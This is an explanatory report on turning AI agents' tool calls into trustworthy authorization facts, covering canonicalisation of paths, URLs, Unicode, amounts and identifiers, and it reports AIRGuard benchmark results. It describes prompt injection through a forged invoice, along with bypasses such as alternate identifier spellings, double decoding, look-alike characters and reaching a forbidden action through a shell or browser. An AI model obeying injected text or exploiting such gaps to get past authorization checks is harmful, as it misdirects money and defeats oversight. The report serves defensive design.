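# Turning AI agents' tool calls into facts an authorization policy can trust

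## From a model's tool call to a policy decision

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on the model's output. The software may read files, search a mailbox, send messages or move money, but the model only produces text. To use a tool, the model outputs a *tool call*, which contains the tool's name and a set of arguments, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for named values. The software parses the call and runs the tool.

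A careful application checks the call before running it. It can use a *policy engine*, a program that applies written rules and returns allow or deny. But the engine cannot apply a rule such as "clerks may pay registered suppliers up to €2,000" to a string of text. Other code, the *request normaliser*, must first determine who is making the request, which operation the call requests, which account it affects and how large the sum is. The normaliser puts this information in a fixed record, and each field of the record is an *authorization fact*.

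The engine then bases its decision only on the record. If the record is wrong, the engine can permit a payment that the rules are meant to stop, even if the rules are correct and it evaluates them correctly.

### Why the arguments are untrusted

In an invented example, Maria, an accounts clerk at a tile wholesaler, tells an agent to pay the March invoice from a supplier, Northgate Paper. The agent searches her mailbox, opens the invoice and writes a call to a payment tool with four arguments: payee, amount, source account and memo. The application can enforce the call's format, for instance by requiring all four arguments, but a correctly formatted call can still name the wrong supplier.

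Models make such mistakes on their own, but even a model that makes none can write a call that pays a fraudster. It has to copy the bank details and the sum from the invoice, which arrived by email from outside the company. If the invoice is forged, the model will copy false details even though it reads the document accurately and follows Maria's instruction faithfully. Good behaviour in the model is therefore not enough to make its arguments trustworthy.

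In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in ordinary-looking input, such as documents, messages or the results of earlier tool calls. The model may follow them because it receives the user's request and everything it reads as one stream of text. OWASP, a foundation that publishes rankings of software security risks, puts prompt injection first among threats to AI applications, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, a policy language for agents, assume that injected text can influence which operations the agent proposes, their arguments and their order. They therefore aim to block a forbidden call even when the agent proposes it deliberately. Their assumption seems right for payments, since an attacker could hide a line in Maria's invoice requesting a different payee or a second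 transfer.

"Inject" can mean two different things here. Programmers speak of "injecting context" when an application attaches the user's identity, the customer organisation or the time of day to a request. This report calls those facts *runtime context*. They come from the application and bypass the model. *Injected text* is text that an attacker plants in what the model reads. A policy engine needs the runtime context and must not let injected text influence its decisions.

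Security specialists at AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and the SANS Institute (a security training organisation) warn that instructions to a model, such as to pay only registered suppliers, can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", Help Net Security reports. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* instead recommends an external, deterministic check before the tool runs, regardless of how the agent arrived at the call.

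### What a policy engine takes in and gives out

Most engines use four kinds of fact. The *principal* is the party on whose authority the request is made. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined it as the entity to which a system grants authorizations. The *action* is the operation, the *resource* is the thing it operates on, and the *context* holds any other conditions the rules use.

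OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft standard from an industry consortium, includes a small worked example. Its only rule permits anyone with an email address at a certain medical company's domain to perform any action on any resource. A patient whose email address is at another domain asks to read his own record. The request lists his email address as the subject, the record's location as the resource, and "read" as the action. Because the email address does not match, the engine returns "NotApplicable", meaning that no rule covers the case. The result depends only on the email address in the subject field, so the engine would have returned "Permit" if the code that built the request had put a company address there.

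That scheme can return Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate, the last for errors during evaluation. The code that enforces the decision determines what happens after the two inconclusive answers. The draft's predecessor, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), describes a "deny-biased" enforcement point, which refuses everything except a Permit, and a "permit-biased" one, which allows everything except a Deny. Only the deny-biased kind makes sense for an agent with access to a bank account. To *fail closed* is to apply the same principle to the facts and deny the call when a needed fact is missing, ambiguous or unsupported.

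AWS describes a current version built for agents, in which a gateway checks every request from an agent to a tool against rules written in Cedar, a policy language. The gateway refuses any request that doesn't match a permit rule, and a forbid rule overrides any permit. The rules can refer to claims in the user's login token (such as role), runtime context (such as the time of day), and the tool's input parameters.

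The model cannot alter the login token or the clock, but it writes the input parameters itself. A cap on the amount still works when the model writes the amount, provided the payment tool pays the same figure the engine checked against the cap. But a rule that requires an approved invoice fails if the model fills in the field that records approval. Default denial at the tool call is therefore reliable only for rules whose facts the model cannot forge. Help Net Security's claim that it holds even while the model is misbehaving and the prompt is poisoned is true only of those rules.

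### Reference monitors and confused deputies

The idea of checking a program's requests from outside the program is much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on computers that users with different security clearances had to share, described a *reference monitor*. The monitor checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It had to be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. One operating system of the day, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to meet the last requirement.

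Saltzer and Schroeder turned the demand that the check always run into a design principle called *complete mediation*, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They added that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Anderson's scheme had likewise required positive identification of all users at all times, but it did not cover how to achieve this.

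That division of labour was tolerable for a machine of 1972. Once the system had identified the user, a program's reference to memory was an address, which hardware could compare with a permitted range. An agent's tool call can contain a supplier's trading name and an amount with a comma in it, which code must interpret before anything can be compared. Because the decision depends on that interpretation, the code that produces it, the normaliser, is part of the monitor and must also meet Anderson's conditions. A tool that the agent can reach without going through the normaliser breaks complete mediation, just as a tool that bypasses the policy engine does.

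The normaliser tends to be the less certain part in practice. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the core of their monitor in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify proofs about the code. They say they trust, without proof, the Python code that translates policies, maps the agent's references to stored values and carries the JSON.

Authorization can also go wrong when the principal is identified correctly. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows this with what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let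 it overwrite the billing data.

Every check ran and returned the correct result for the request it received. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. In terms of authorization facts, the request lacked a field identifying the authority being used. Tymshare partly fixed this by adding a system call to switch between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

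Hardy's preferred remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A program that holds capabilities does not need file names, so it cannot misapply its authority to a name that a stranger supplied. Capabilities are attractive for agents too, but the system still needs a normaliser. Maria refers to "Northgate Paper" and the invoice lists an account number, so some code must decide which capability, if any, they refer to.

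An agent with its own credentials is in the same position as the compiler, since it holds the company's authority and takes names from documents that outsiders wrote. According to AWS, this commonly happens when the application doesn't pass the user's identity along with the tool call, so every call runs with the agent's permissions.

### The context handler

Access-control standards have had a component for this conversion for more than twenty years. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML)* (2002) already drew a "context handler" in its data-flow diagram, between the point that intercepts a request and the engine that judges it. In the later version 3.0 the handler receives the request in its native format and builds a canonical one, with a single agreed layout. When the engine asks for further attributes, such as the user's role, the handler fetches them from outside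 sources. It then translates the answer back. ("Context" in XACML means this whole canonical request together with the response, a wider sense than runtime context.)

OASIS included the handler so that administrators would not have to write the same policy anew for each source of requests, such as a web server, a remote-access gateway or an email program. A policy author can ignore the native formats but must rely on the handler's conversion of attributes, which is "outside the scope" of the specification. The specification also lets the handler obtain values by any means deemed appropriate. The OASIS draft of 2026 keeps the definition of the handler word for word and still leaves the conversion to implementers.

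That was defensible when the native request came from a web server with a fixed format. When a model writes the request, two of the standard's defaults look riskier. First, if an attribute is missing, version 3.0 by default gives the engine an empty collection and raises no error. For example, if a rule denies payments to blocked payees and the record has no payee, the comparison is false, the denial does not apply, and a broader permit rule can decide the case. Policy authors can mark an attribute as mandatory, so that its absence produces an Indeterminate result. Where denials take precedence over permits, a deny-biased enforcement point will then refuse the payment. Second, if the incoming request already contains the current time, the handler must use that value. This is harmless when the value comes from a trusted gateway, but a normaliser that copied model-written fields into the request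 would let the model set the current time.

### The invoice as a record

Under the one relevant rule at Maria's company, a clerk may pay a registered supplier up to €2,000 per invoice from the operating account. The table shows the model's call beside the record the engine should receive. The source account is the resource, and the payee and amount are conditions.

| Field | In the raw call | In the record | Who may supply it |
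|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Absent | Maria, clerk, at her company | The login session, never the model |
| Action | `send_payment` | Create a payment | The model picks the tool; the application's fixed mapping names the action |
| Source account | "main" | Operating account OP-01 | The model may propose; the company's account list resolves the name |
| Payee | "Northgate Paper Ltd." and the bank account number printed on the invoice | Supplier S-0417 and the bank account on file | The model may propose; the supplier register supplies identity and bank details |
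| Amount | "1,240.00" | 124,000 cents, in euros | The model may propose; the invoice Maria meant must support it |
| Memo | "March invoice 3071" | The same text | The model; no rule may rely on it |
| Time and approval state | Absent | Current time; no approval yet | The application |
| Origin of each argument | Absent | Supplier's name from Maria; bank number and sum from the email | The application's own log |

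With this record, the engine permits the payment if the bank account on the invoice matches the one on file. If the accounts differ, the payee is ambiguous and the normaliser should fail closed.

Now suppose the normaliser keeps the supplier's name and drops the account number. The engine finds a registered supplier and a sum below the limit, so it permits the call. The payment tool then sends the money to the account number on the forged invoice. The rule about registered suppliers was sound, but the engine checked it against the name and not the account number, which determined where the money went. Payee and source account are *authority-bearing arguments* because their values determine whom or what the call reaches, so the record has to hold them in the form the tool will act on.

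The way a value is written can cause the same problem. A German-style invoice might ask for "12.400" euros, meaning €12,400. A normaliser that treats the point as a decimal sign records €12.40, far below Maria's limit, while the payment tool may interpret it as €12,400. Recording the wrong principal is an error that is harder to notice. If the record names the agent's service account instead of Maria, and that account may pay anyone, the engine will permit payments that Maria has no right to make.

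Looking up the payee in a register is safer, but the company must then trust the register. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge the equivalent weakness in their own system, where a compromised directory can return a wrong address and the monitor will still be following its lookup rule correctly. Anyone who can edit the supplier register at Maria's company can redirect payments, so changes to the register need their own check.

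The amount is harder, because Maria never stated one. She asked for "the March invoice", and the €1,240 figure comes from a document that somebody else wrote. The normaliser can format that figure correctly, and the engine can confirm that it is well within the limit, but neither step establishes that Maria agreed to pay that sum.

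## Giving each value one spelling

Before the normaliser can establish what Maria agreed to pay, it must convert the sum, the payee and every other argument to its *canonical form*, the single agreed spelling of a value that people and programs write in several ways. Programmers call this conversion canonicalisation. Without it, a policy engine that compares strings character by character would treat "OP-01" and "op-01" as different accounts, even if the bank treats them as one.

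The designers of Cedar, the policy language that AWS's gateway uses, deliberately left the conversion to the application. Cedar has no operators for reformatting strings, and its documentation page *Security requirement* gives two reasons. First, such operators would disrupt the automated reasoning that developers use to analyse policies. Second, the people who write policies may be customers of the service or work outside the team that built it, and they shouldn't each have to discover its formatting rules.

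The page gives the example of a URL (a web address) for a service that returns the same content even if the host name is in capitals or the path starts with extra slashes. A permit rule that names the ordinary spelling will not match these variants. The Cedar developers recommend splitting the URL into separate fields for the transport, host, path and query parameters, and normalising the strings before passing them to the engine.

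The second example is more serious. A UUID is an identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits, and the service accepts it in upper or lower case, with or without dashes. A forbid rule names one object by its UUID in lower case with dashes. A caller who writes the UUID in another accepted form gets past the rule and retrieves the object.

### Missed matches and false matches

The UUID example is a *missed match*, in which two spellings of the same thing receive different canonical forms. The opposite error is a *false match*, in which two different things receive the same canonical form. *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes* (Thaler, 2013), an Internet Architecture Board document, calls these false negatives and false positives, respectively. The harm from each error depends on whether a matching rule grants or refuses access.

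| Error | Effect on a permit rule | Effect on a forbid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missed match | Refuses a call it should allow | Fails to stop a call it should stop |
| False match | Allows a call it should refuse | Stops a call it should let through |

If a policy has only permit rules that name the allowed values, and the engine denies everything else, a missed match can never cause the engine to allow a call, so an attacker gains nothing by using an odd spelling. The canonicaliser can therefore miss some spellings and still be safe, provided that it never gives two different things the same spelling.

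That changes once the policy contains an exception. The forbid rule on the UUID matters only because some broader rule permits the caller to read objects. Any spelling that the canonicaliser fails to recognise won't match the forbid rule, so the broader rule will allow the read. An exception inside a permit rule has the same weakness. Under "permit payments unless the payee is on the blocked list", a missed match on the blocked list lets the payment through.

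Policy authors should therefore list what is allowed wherever they can, and base any exceptions on values that programs can compare exactly. Thaler divides identifiers into three classes. "Absolute" identifiers match only if every byte is the same, "definite" ones have a single well-defined comparison method, and "indefinite" ones, such as human names, have none. He advises against indefinite identifiers in any system that uses the same kind of identifier both to allow and to deny access.

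Designers can usually reduce either false matches or missed matches by accepting more of the other. According to Thaler, the URL standard strictly avoids false matches and accepts some missed ones, which suits permit rules. It works poorly for blocklists, so a rule that lets an agent fetch any page not on a blocklist may let through some forbidden pages.

### Whose idea of sameness

The *executor* is the tool, server or program that carries out the call. Write *E(x)* for the object that the executor reaches when it receives the value *x*, and *c(x)* for the canonical form. The normaliser needs

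*c(x) = c(y)* exactly when *E(x) = E(y)*.

A canonicaliser misses a match when *E(x)* and *E(y)* are the same but it gives *x* and *y* different canonical forms, and it makes a false match when it gives them the same form but the executor reaches two different objects. Because this test depends on *E*, no canonicaliser can be correct for every tool. Masinter, a co-author of the URL standard, made this point in a comment on later work, saying that every program that processes URLs implicitly defines its own equivalence, under which two URLs are the same if the program gives the same result for both.

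The extra slashes in Cedar's URL example are harmless because that service ignores them. But merging repeated slashes isn't one of the general normalisation steps in the URL standard, and another server may return a different page for each path. A normaliser that merged slashes for every server would create false matches.

Thaler describes an invented case in which a company issues access tokens for its employees' accounts at an outside service. The company's software consistently treats the part of a URL after a "#" as significant, and the service's software consistently ignores it. A dishonest employee can then register an account that the company considers new but the service treats as a colleague's. When the company issues a valid token for the new account, the service opens the colleague's account.

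Applying the function a second time must also change nothing, so that *c(c(x)) = c(x)*. A gateway and a tool may each canonicalise the same value, and if the second pass alters it, the tool acts on a value that the engine did not check. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2025), the annex that defines standard forms for text, lists this property among the design goals. The property is easy to get wrong, and the Unicode committee had to issue a correction on it for versions before 4.1.0, which *Corrigendum #5 issued* (McGowan, 2005) announced.

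Because of this property, the normaliser can also simply reject a call if *c(x)* differs from *x*, instead of repairing the value. This would annoy people typing into a form, but an agent can read the error and rewrite the call in the required spelling.

### Decoding before checking

Validating a value before canonicalising it is also a weakness, listed as *CWE-180* in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. In the entry's example, a program is allowed to use files in only one directory. It checks that a file's path starts with that directory's name and then works out the canonical path. But a path can start with the right name and still lead outside the directory through "..", which stands for the parent directory. The corrected program canonicalises the path first and checks the result.

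The corrected code still computes the canonical path twice, once for the check and once for the value it returns. If the file system changes in between, the two results can differ. A normaliser should compute the canonical form once, then check and return that result.

URLs need more care because they can contain encoded characters. A percent sign and two hexadecimal digits stand for one byte, so "%41" means "A". Berners-Lee (2005), in *URI Generic Syntax*, the URL standard, specifies the order:

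1. Split the URL into its components.
2. Decode each component.
3. Run the security checks on the decoded data.

Splitting has to come before decoding because a decoded slash or question mark could be mistaken for a separator. MITRE adds that a program must never decode the same input twice. For example, "%2541" decodes to "%41", which a second pass turns into "A". If the normaliser decodes once and the tool decodes again, the tool acts on an unchecked value. The catalogue's entry on authorization, reproduced in CVE Find's *CWE-551 Detail*, applies both requirements to access decisions.

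MITRE's *CWE-647* covers authorization decisions based on non-canonical URL paths. Backslash Security's copy of the entry, *Use of Non-Canonical URL Paths for Authorization Decisions*, recommends writing policies on the canonical path and rejecting all other encodings, and suggests that a default-deny rule can reject them. That works if the policy contains only permit rules. If it grants a broad permission with exceptions, an unusual encoding of a forbidden path matches the broad permission but not the exception, so the normaliser has to reject it explicitly.

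Developers still make these mistakes, although MITRE's entry on checking too early dates from 2006. Radical Notion's *CWE-180*, a private tracker, lists 39 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities of this type so far in 2026, against 3 in 2025, though more careful labelling could account for much of the increase. In one critical 2026 case, unchecked URL handling in Varnish Cache, a program that stores copies of web pages, allowed callers to bypass authentication. Although Varnish is not an agent tool, a tool that fetches pages for an agent has to interpret URLs in the same way.

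### File paths

The file that a relative path such as "invoices/march.pdf" refers to depends on the directory the executor will start from. The normaliser must join the path to that directory to get a full path, then resolve any "." and ".." parts.

If a path goes through a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another place in the file system, the normaliser can't find the canonical path by editing the text alone. Suppose "/work/shared" is a link to "/archive/2025". Editing the text reduces "/work/shared/.." to "/work", but a Unix system follows the link first and ends up in "/archive". The normaliser therefore has to look up which links exist at that moment. It has to do this on the machine where the tool will run, because a gateway in another container has a different file system. A link can also change after the lookup, so the executor has to be designed to handle that.

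If the tool is about to create a file, there is no file to look up yet, so the normaliser can resolve the parent directory, which must exist, and then check that the new name is a single file name rather than a path.

Whether letter case matters also depends on the file system. Where the system ignores case, many spellings lead to the same file, and Thaler warns that missed matches can be common. Converting every path to lower case solves this but creates false matches on a system that treats "Report" and "report" as two files. Looking up the spelling the file system has stored is safer. But a hard link gives one file two equally valid paths, and no lookup can determine which is canonical. A rule that protects a particular file should therefore compare the number the file system uses to identify it.

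The comparison can go wrong even with canonical paths. MITRE's corrected program checks that the path starts with "/safe_dir/". Without the final slash, a different directory called "/safe_dir_old" would also pass.

### URLs and hosts

Berners-Lee describes the variations that a program can remove from a web address using only the address's text and the rules of its scheme (the part at the front, such as "http").

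| Part | What varies | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme and host | Capitals or lower case | Lower case |
| Percent codes | Case of the hexadecimal digits | Capitals |
| Letters, digits and four marks (- . _ ~) | Plain or percent-encoded | Plain |
| Path | "." and ".." parts | Resolved, with none left |
| Empty path | Nothing or "/" | "/" |
| Port | Default port given or left out | Left out |

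Query parameters have no such rule. Thaler notes that the standard leaves open whether their order matters. A record like Cedar's, with one field per parameter, cannot show that a parameter appeared twice with different values. If the normaliser keeps the first value and the server uses the second, the policy engine checks the wrong value. The normaliser should reject duplicate parameters unless the server's handling of them is known.

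A URL can also include a user name and an "@" sign before the real host. Berners-Lee warns that a human reader can mistake a long user name for a trusted host. A program that searches the URL's text for an approved name can make the same mistake, so the normaliser must get the host from a proper parser. Agent tools rarely need user names in URLs, and the simplest option is to refuse URLs that contain them.

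Rules often keep a fetching tool away from a company's internal network by forbidding certain ranges of numeric addresses. If a forbidden address doesn't match the rule, the call goes through. This can happen because many systems accept several spellings of one address. Thaler explains that "10.0.258" and "10.0.1.2" are the same because the last number can fill two places. Berners-Lee's remedy is to convert the address to a number and filter on that. The newer, longer IPv6 addresses also have many spellings, and a range of them represents the older kind, so the filter has to cover both kinds.

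Thaler rejects treating two host names as equal because they lead to the same numeric address. Unrelated organisations can share an address, one name can have several, and a lookup can give different results depending on where it is made. A lookup is still necessary when the rule concerns the network, as with internal addresses. The normaliser should then record the numeric address as a separate fact alongside the name.

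Host names in non-Latin alphabets have up to three spellings: the characters themselves, percent codes, and an encoding in plain letters that begins with "xn--". The normaliser has to convert them all to one of these before it checks whether the host is valid.

### Text that looks the same

Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, often allows more than one sequence for the same letter. For example, "Ç" can be a single character or a "C" followed by a separate cedilla. Converting text to the form called NFC combines the letter and its mark into one character where possible, so both spellings become identical. It doesn't change text in plain English letters.

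A stronger form, NFKC, also removes differences of style. It turns a ligature such as "ﬁ" into two letters and a raised "⁵" into an ordinary "5". Whistler warns that programs must not apply it blindly to arbitrary text. For example, some shops print twelve euros fifty as "€12⁵⁰", which NFKC turns into "€1250". NFKC is reasonable for user names or product codes with a restricted alphabet, but a poor choice for amounts or free text.

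NFKC can also produce characters that act as separators. Thaler points out that an attacker could use this to insert an "@" into an email address or a dot into a host name after a check has passed. Text normalisation, like decoding, should therefore happen before validation. The normaliser may have to normalise again after it joins two strings, such as a directory and a file name, because joining two normalised strings does not always produce a normalised one.

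The Unicode version also matters a little, because a gateway and a tool may easily run different ones. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2026), which already covers version 18.0, guarantees the same normalized result across versions from 4.1 onwards only for characters that exist in both. Rejecting characters that either the gateway or the tool does not recognise avoids the problem.

None of this deals with look-alike characters. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look identical in most fonts but are different characters, and a system may have a separate account under each spelling. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2023), a draft of the relevant standard, covers how to detect look-alikes and words that mix scripts. The consortium also publishes a list that maps about 6,565 characters to the ones they resemble.

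A normaliser should not use that list to rewrite names, since doing so would create a false match by merging two real accounts. The standard says the mappings "should definitely not be used as a normalization of identifiers" (quoted in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the developer paultendo). The normaliser should instead use the list to detect lookalikes, and stop the call if a payee's name resembles a registered supplier's but uses different characters.

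### Identifiers and email addresses

Even a correctly spelled identifier can refer to the wrong person. The Cedar developers describe a policy that grants access to the user name "alice". Alice leaves, another Alice joins and takes the same user name, and the old policy now applies to her. They recommend identifiers that never change and that nobody will reuse, such as UUIDs. People can keep using names, but the normaliser should translate them into these identifiers before the engine makes any comparison.

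Some identifiers are unique only within one organisation. "Main" refers to account OP-01 at Maria's company but to a different account at another customer of the same software. The record must therefore include both the organisation and the account.

Email addresses are harder to normalise. The part after the "@" is a host name, so capitals don't matter there, but the receiving domain sets the rules for the part before it, and an outsider cannot know whether "Foo" and "foo" reach the same mailbox. Thaler therefore classes email addresses as indefinite and considers them suitable only for permit rules. An exact comparison is sound for a rule that an agent may write to three named addresses, but not for a rule that it may write to anyone except one named address, because another spelling might reach the same mailbox. The policy author could instead forbid the whole domain, or permit only people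 whom the normaliser can find in the company directory.

### Amounts, currencies and dates

Cedar's whole-number type suits money if the normaliser records amounts in cents, which avoids the decimal point. The normaliser should reject negative amounts, which would pass any upper limit, and amounts too large for the type, which holds values up to about 9.2 quintillion. If a calculation in a policy exceeds that maximum, the policy fails with an error and the engine ignores it. The engine could therefore ignore a forbid rule against large totals when a total exceeds the maximum.

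Cedar also has a decimal type, but it would parse the German-style "12.400" from the earlier example as 12.4 instead of 12,400, without raising an error. Cedar's documentation, as copied by Context7, lists "123.456" as a valid decimal string, so three digits after the point are allowed.

Every amount also needs a currency, and a symbol may not be enough, since several countries use "$" for their dollars. Currencies also differ in their smallest unit. The euro is divided into a hundred cents, while the yen has no smaller unit in use. Comparing a payment in dollars with a limit in euros requires an exchange rate, which the application must supply. If it doesn't, the normaliser should fail closed.

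Dates can also be ambiguous. "03/04/2026" is 3 April in most of Europe and 4 March in the United States. The tool's definition should require the model to use the canonical form, which puts the year first. "Tomorrow" depends on the time zone and the current date, which must come from the application's clock.

The canonical form of a moment in time is its UTC time. A local time can be ambiguous, as when the clocks go back in Berlin on 25 October 2026 and 02:30 occurs twice. A due date is a calendar day, so it needs the time zone of whoever enforces it. When someone makes a payment at 23:30 in Lisbon, it is already 00:30 the next day for a bank in Berlin.

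### Lists

If a tool accepts several recipients, each one is an authority-bearing argument, and the normaliser must canonicalise them all. The rule must then require every recipient to be acceptable. A rule that checks only the first recipient, or only whether any recipient is approved, can allow a call that also includes an unacceptable address.

An empty recipient list needs separate handling because "every recipient is approved" is true when there are none. This is harmless if the tool then sends nothing, but dangerous if the tool takes an empty list to mean everyone. Some tools accept several addresses in one string, separated by commas or semicolons, and the normaliser must split that string exactly as the tool does. A single address may belong to a mailing list, and then only a lookup shows who will receive the message.

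Cedar represents lists as sets, which ignore order and repetition. This is fine for recipients but wrong for a batch of payments, because two identical payments of €1,240 become one. If Maria's limit applied to the whole batch, the €2,480 total would exceed it, but the engine would receive only €1,240. The normaliser should either add up the batch itself and record the total, or give each payment a unique number.

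### The payee and the amount on the invoice

A company name such as "Northgate Paper Ltd." may not identify a single company, so the normaliser should use it only to search the supplier register. It can convert the name to NFC, trim leading and trailing spaces, and look for an exact match among the names and known aliases on file. Removing endings such as "Ltd." would find more suppliers, but it could confuse Northgate Paper Ltd. with a separate company, Northgate Paper GmbH.

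The search must return exactly one supplier, here S-0417, and that number goes into the record. If it returns none, the payment waits until somebody adds the alias to the register. This delay is tolerable, and it happens because the company's rule is a permit rule. If the search returns two, the normaliser fails closed.

The normaliser also has to compare the bank account number printed on the invoice with the one on file. European account numbers (IBANs) usually appear on paper in groups of four characters and in databases without spaces. Removing the spaces and capitalising the letters gives the canonical form, which must match the number on file. An IBAN also contains two check digits that expose most typing errors, but they don't protect against a forger, whose own account number is valid.

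The amount is "1,240.00". It contains both a comma and a period, so the last one must be the decimal point, and the normaliser can record 124,000 cents. The call doesn't include a currency, but in this example the tool always pays in the currency of the source account. The normaliser therefore records euros, and it must refuse an invoice in any other currency. The engine compares 124,000 with the limit of 200,000 and permits the payment.

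The German-style "12.400" has only one separator, with three digits after it, so from the text alone it could mean 12,400 or 12.4. The normaliser should not guess.

The company could keep the ambiguity from reaching the normaliser by making the tool accept only whole cents. The model would then have to convert "12.400" itself, and if it chose the wrong reading, it would write 1240, which passes every format check. The strict format is still worth having because it guarantees that the engine and the payment tool read the same figure. But to check whether that figure matches the invoice, the normaliser needs the total from a source other than the model, such as an electronic invoice with a separate field for it.

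## Turning tool calls into actions and effects

The normaliser has a supplier number, an account number and a sum in cents, but it still has to record what the call would do with them. This was easy for Maria's payment because the application's fixed mapping turned `send_payment` into the action "create a payment". The mapping is harder to write when one tool can do several things or when the agent can reach the same result through several tools.

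### Why a tool's name is not an action

Suppose Maria's agent has a `manage_payment` tool, whose `mode` argument can be "draft", "submit" or "cancel". A rule that checks only the tool's name has to permit all three or none, so the normaliser needs to read the argument and map each mode to its own action. A general web request tool is an extreme case, since its arguments determine whether a call reads a page or deletes an account.

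One call can also do two things. If a payment call includes an instruction to save the payee for later, it both moves money and changes the list of payees. The record then needs two actions, and the engine has to permit both.

It is more dangerous when several tools can produce the same result. If the company forbids `send_payment` for sums above €2,000, the agent may still have a tool that uploads payment files to the bank, a browser that can fill in the bank's own form, and a shell, which runs typed commands. A rule about `send_payment` covers none of these. This is another missed match, caused by different ways of acting instead of different spellings. Even a policy made only of permit rules can have this gap, because a rule that permits the browser for some other purpose also lets the agent use the bank's form.

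*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a similar example from software development. An agent is allowed to grant read access to one repository, and a policy check guards the dialog box for granting it. But a command-line program that nobody registered with the policy system writes to the same database, so the agent can use it to make the same change without any check.

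Coding agents already have this problem. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, a path rule for "Edit" applies to all the built-in tools that edit files, so it is effectively a rule about an action, and the policy author doesn't have to list the tools. But if the author writes the path rule under the name of the file-writing tool, Claude Code accepts the rule and never applies it.

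Claude Code's permission rules also cover only its built-in tools and the file commands it recognises. A rule against reading a file does not stop a script from opening it. Restricting the web-fetching tool to approved sites does not keep the agent off the rest of the network if it can run shell commands. For restrictions that must hold, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system blocks access no matter which program attempts it.

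### AIRGuard's four fields

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that sits between an agent and its tools and converts every call into four fields.

- The *capability* is a label from a fixed vocabulary, such as read, write or execute. Tools from different frameworks that do the same thing get the same label.
- The *target* is the particular object the call acts on.
- The *expected effect* is a short structured description of the change that people or systems outside the agent would see. AIRGuard checks this description and ignores the agent's own account of its intentions.
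- The *influencing resource* is the document, script or tool output that most directly led the agent to propose the call.

AIRGuard compares these fields with a record of the authority in force, which lists the permitted capabilities and targets, who granted them, to whom and for how long. The fields and the record use the same vocabulary, so AIRGuard can compare capabilities and targets mechanically. Only a trusted source, such as the user or the organisation's policy, can grant authority, so a web page can't. Depending on the result, AIRGuard allows the call, blocks it or chooses one of five responses in between, such as asking the user or running the call in a sandbox. It also estimates the risk of sensitive calls and may respond more strictly when the risk is high, but a low estimate can't permit a call that the authority doesn't cover.

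Code can fill some of the four fields more reliably than others. A developer can record each tool's capability once, and the target is usually among the arguments. The expected effect is harder to fill in, because a developer can tell little from an unfamiliar script's name about what it does. AIRGuard may read the script before allowing it to run, but then the field contains a judgment rather than a looked-up fact.

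A single target field also can't hold both the source account and the payee of a payment, so the normaliser would have to put one of them into the effect description.

Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 50 benign tasks and 91 attacks, which are delivered through add-on instructions and helper scripts in the agent's workspace. DTAP-150 has 100 attacks and 50 benign tasks in coding, file management, finance, law and telecoms. Its tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The table shows the percentages of attacks that succeeded and benign tasks that the agent completed, without a defence and with AIRGuard.

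| Benchmark | Model | Attacks: none → AIRGuard | Benign tasks: none → AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap | Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 → 3.3 | 88 → 84 |
| AgentTrap | Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3 → 5.5 | 88 → 84 |
| AgentTrap | GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2 → 8.8 | 94 → 90 |
| AgentTrap | GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7 → 9.9 | 94 → 94 |
| DTAP-150 | Haiku 4.5 | 18 → 6 | 94 → 76 |
| DTAP-150 | Sonnet 4.6 | 7 → 1 | 90 → 72 |
| DTAP-150 | GPT-5.4-mini | 22 → 4 | 86 → 75 |
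| DTAP-150 | GPT-5.3-codex | 27 → 3 | 90 → 78 |

Attack success fell in every row. On DTAP-150, the share of benign tasks the agents completed also fell by 11 to 18 percentage points, which is a large loss for a business. Two competing defences caused larger drops there. With ARGUS, which checks whether trustworthy evidence supports the agent's decisions, agents completed 52 to 60% of benign tasks. With MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's request masked and compares the tool calls, they completed 42 to 52%.

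AIRGuard did not always perform best. With Sonnet 4.6 on AgentTrap, ARGUS stopped as many attacks and completed slightly more benign tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini on the same benchmark, both ARGUS and MELON did worse than no defence, so small differences between the systems probably don't mean much.

Qin and colleagues also put AIRGuard's policy into the model's prompt without enforcing it. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, this reduced attack success only from 22% to 17%, while enforcing the policy reduced it to 4%. The result is good evidence for checking calls outside the model, but weaker evidence for the four fields in particular, because full AIRGuard also includes trust labels, risk estimates and a log of earlier calls, and the experiment did not separate their contributions.

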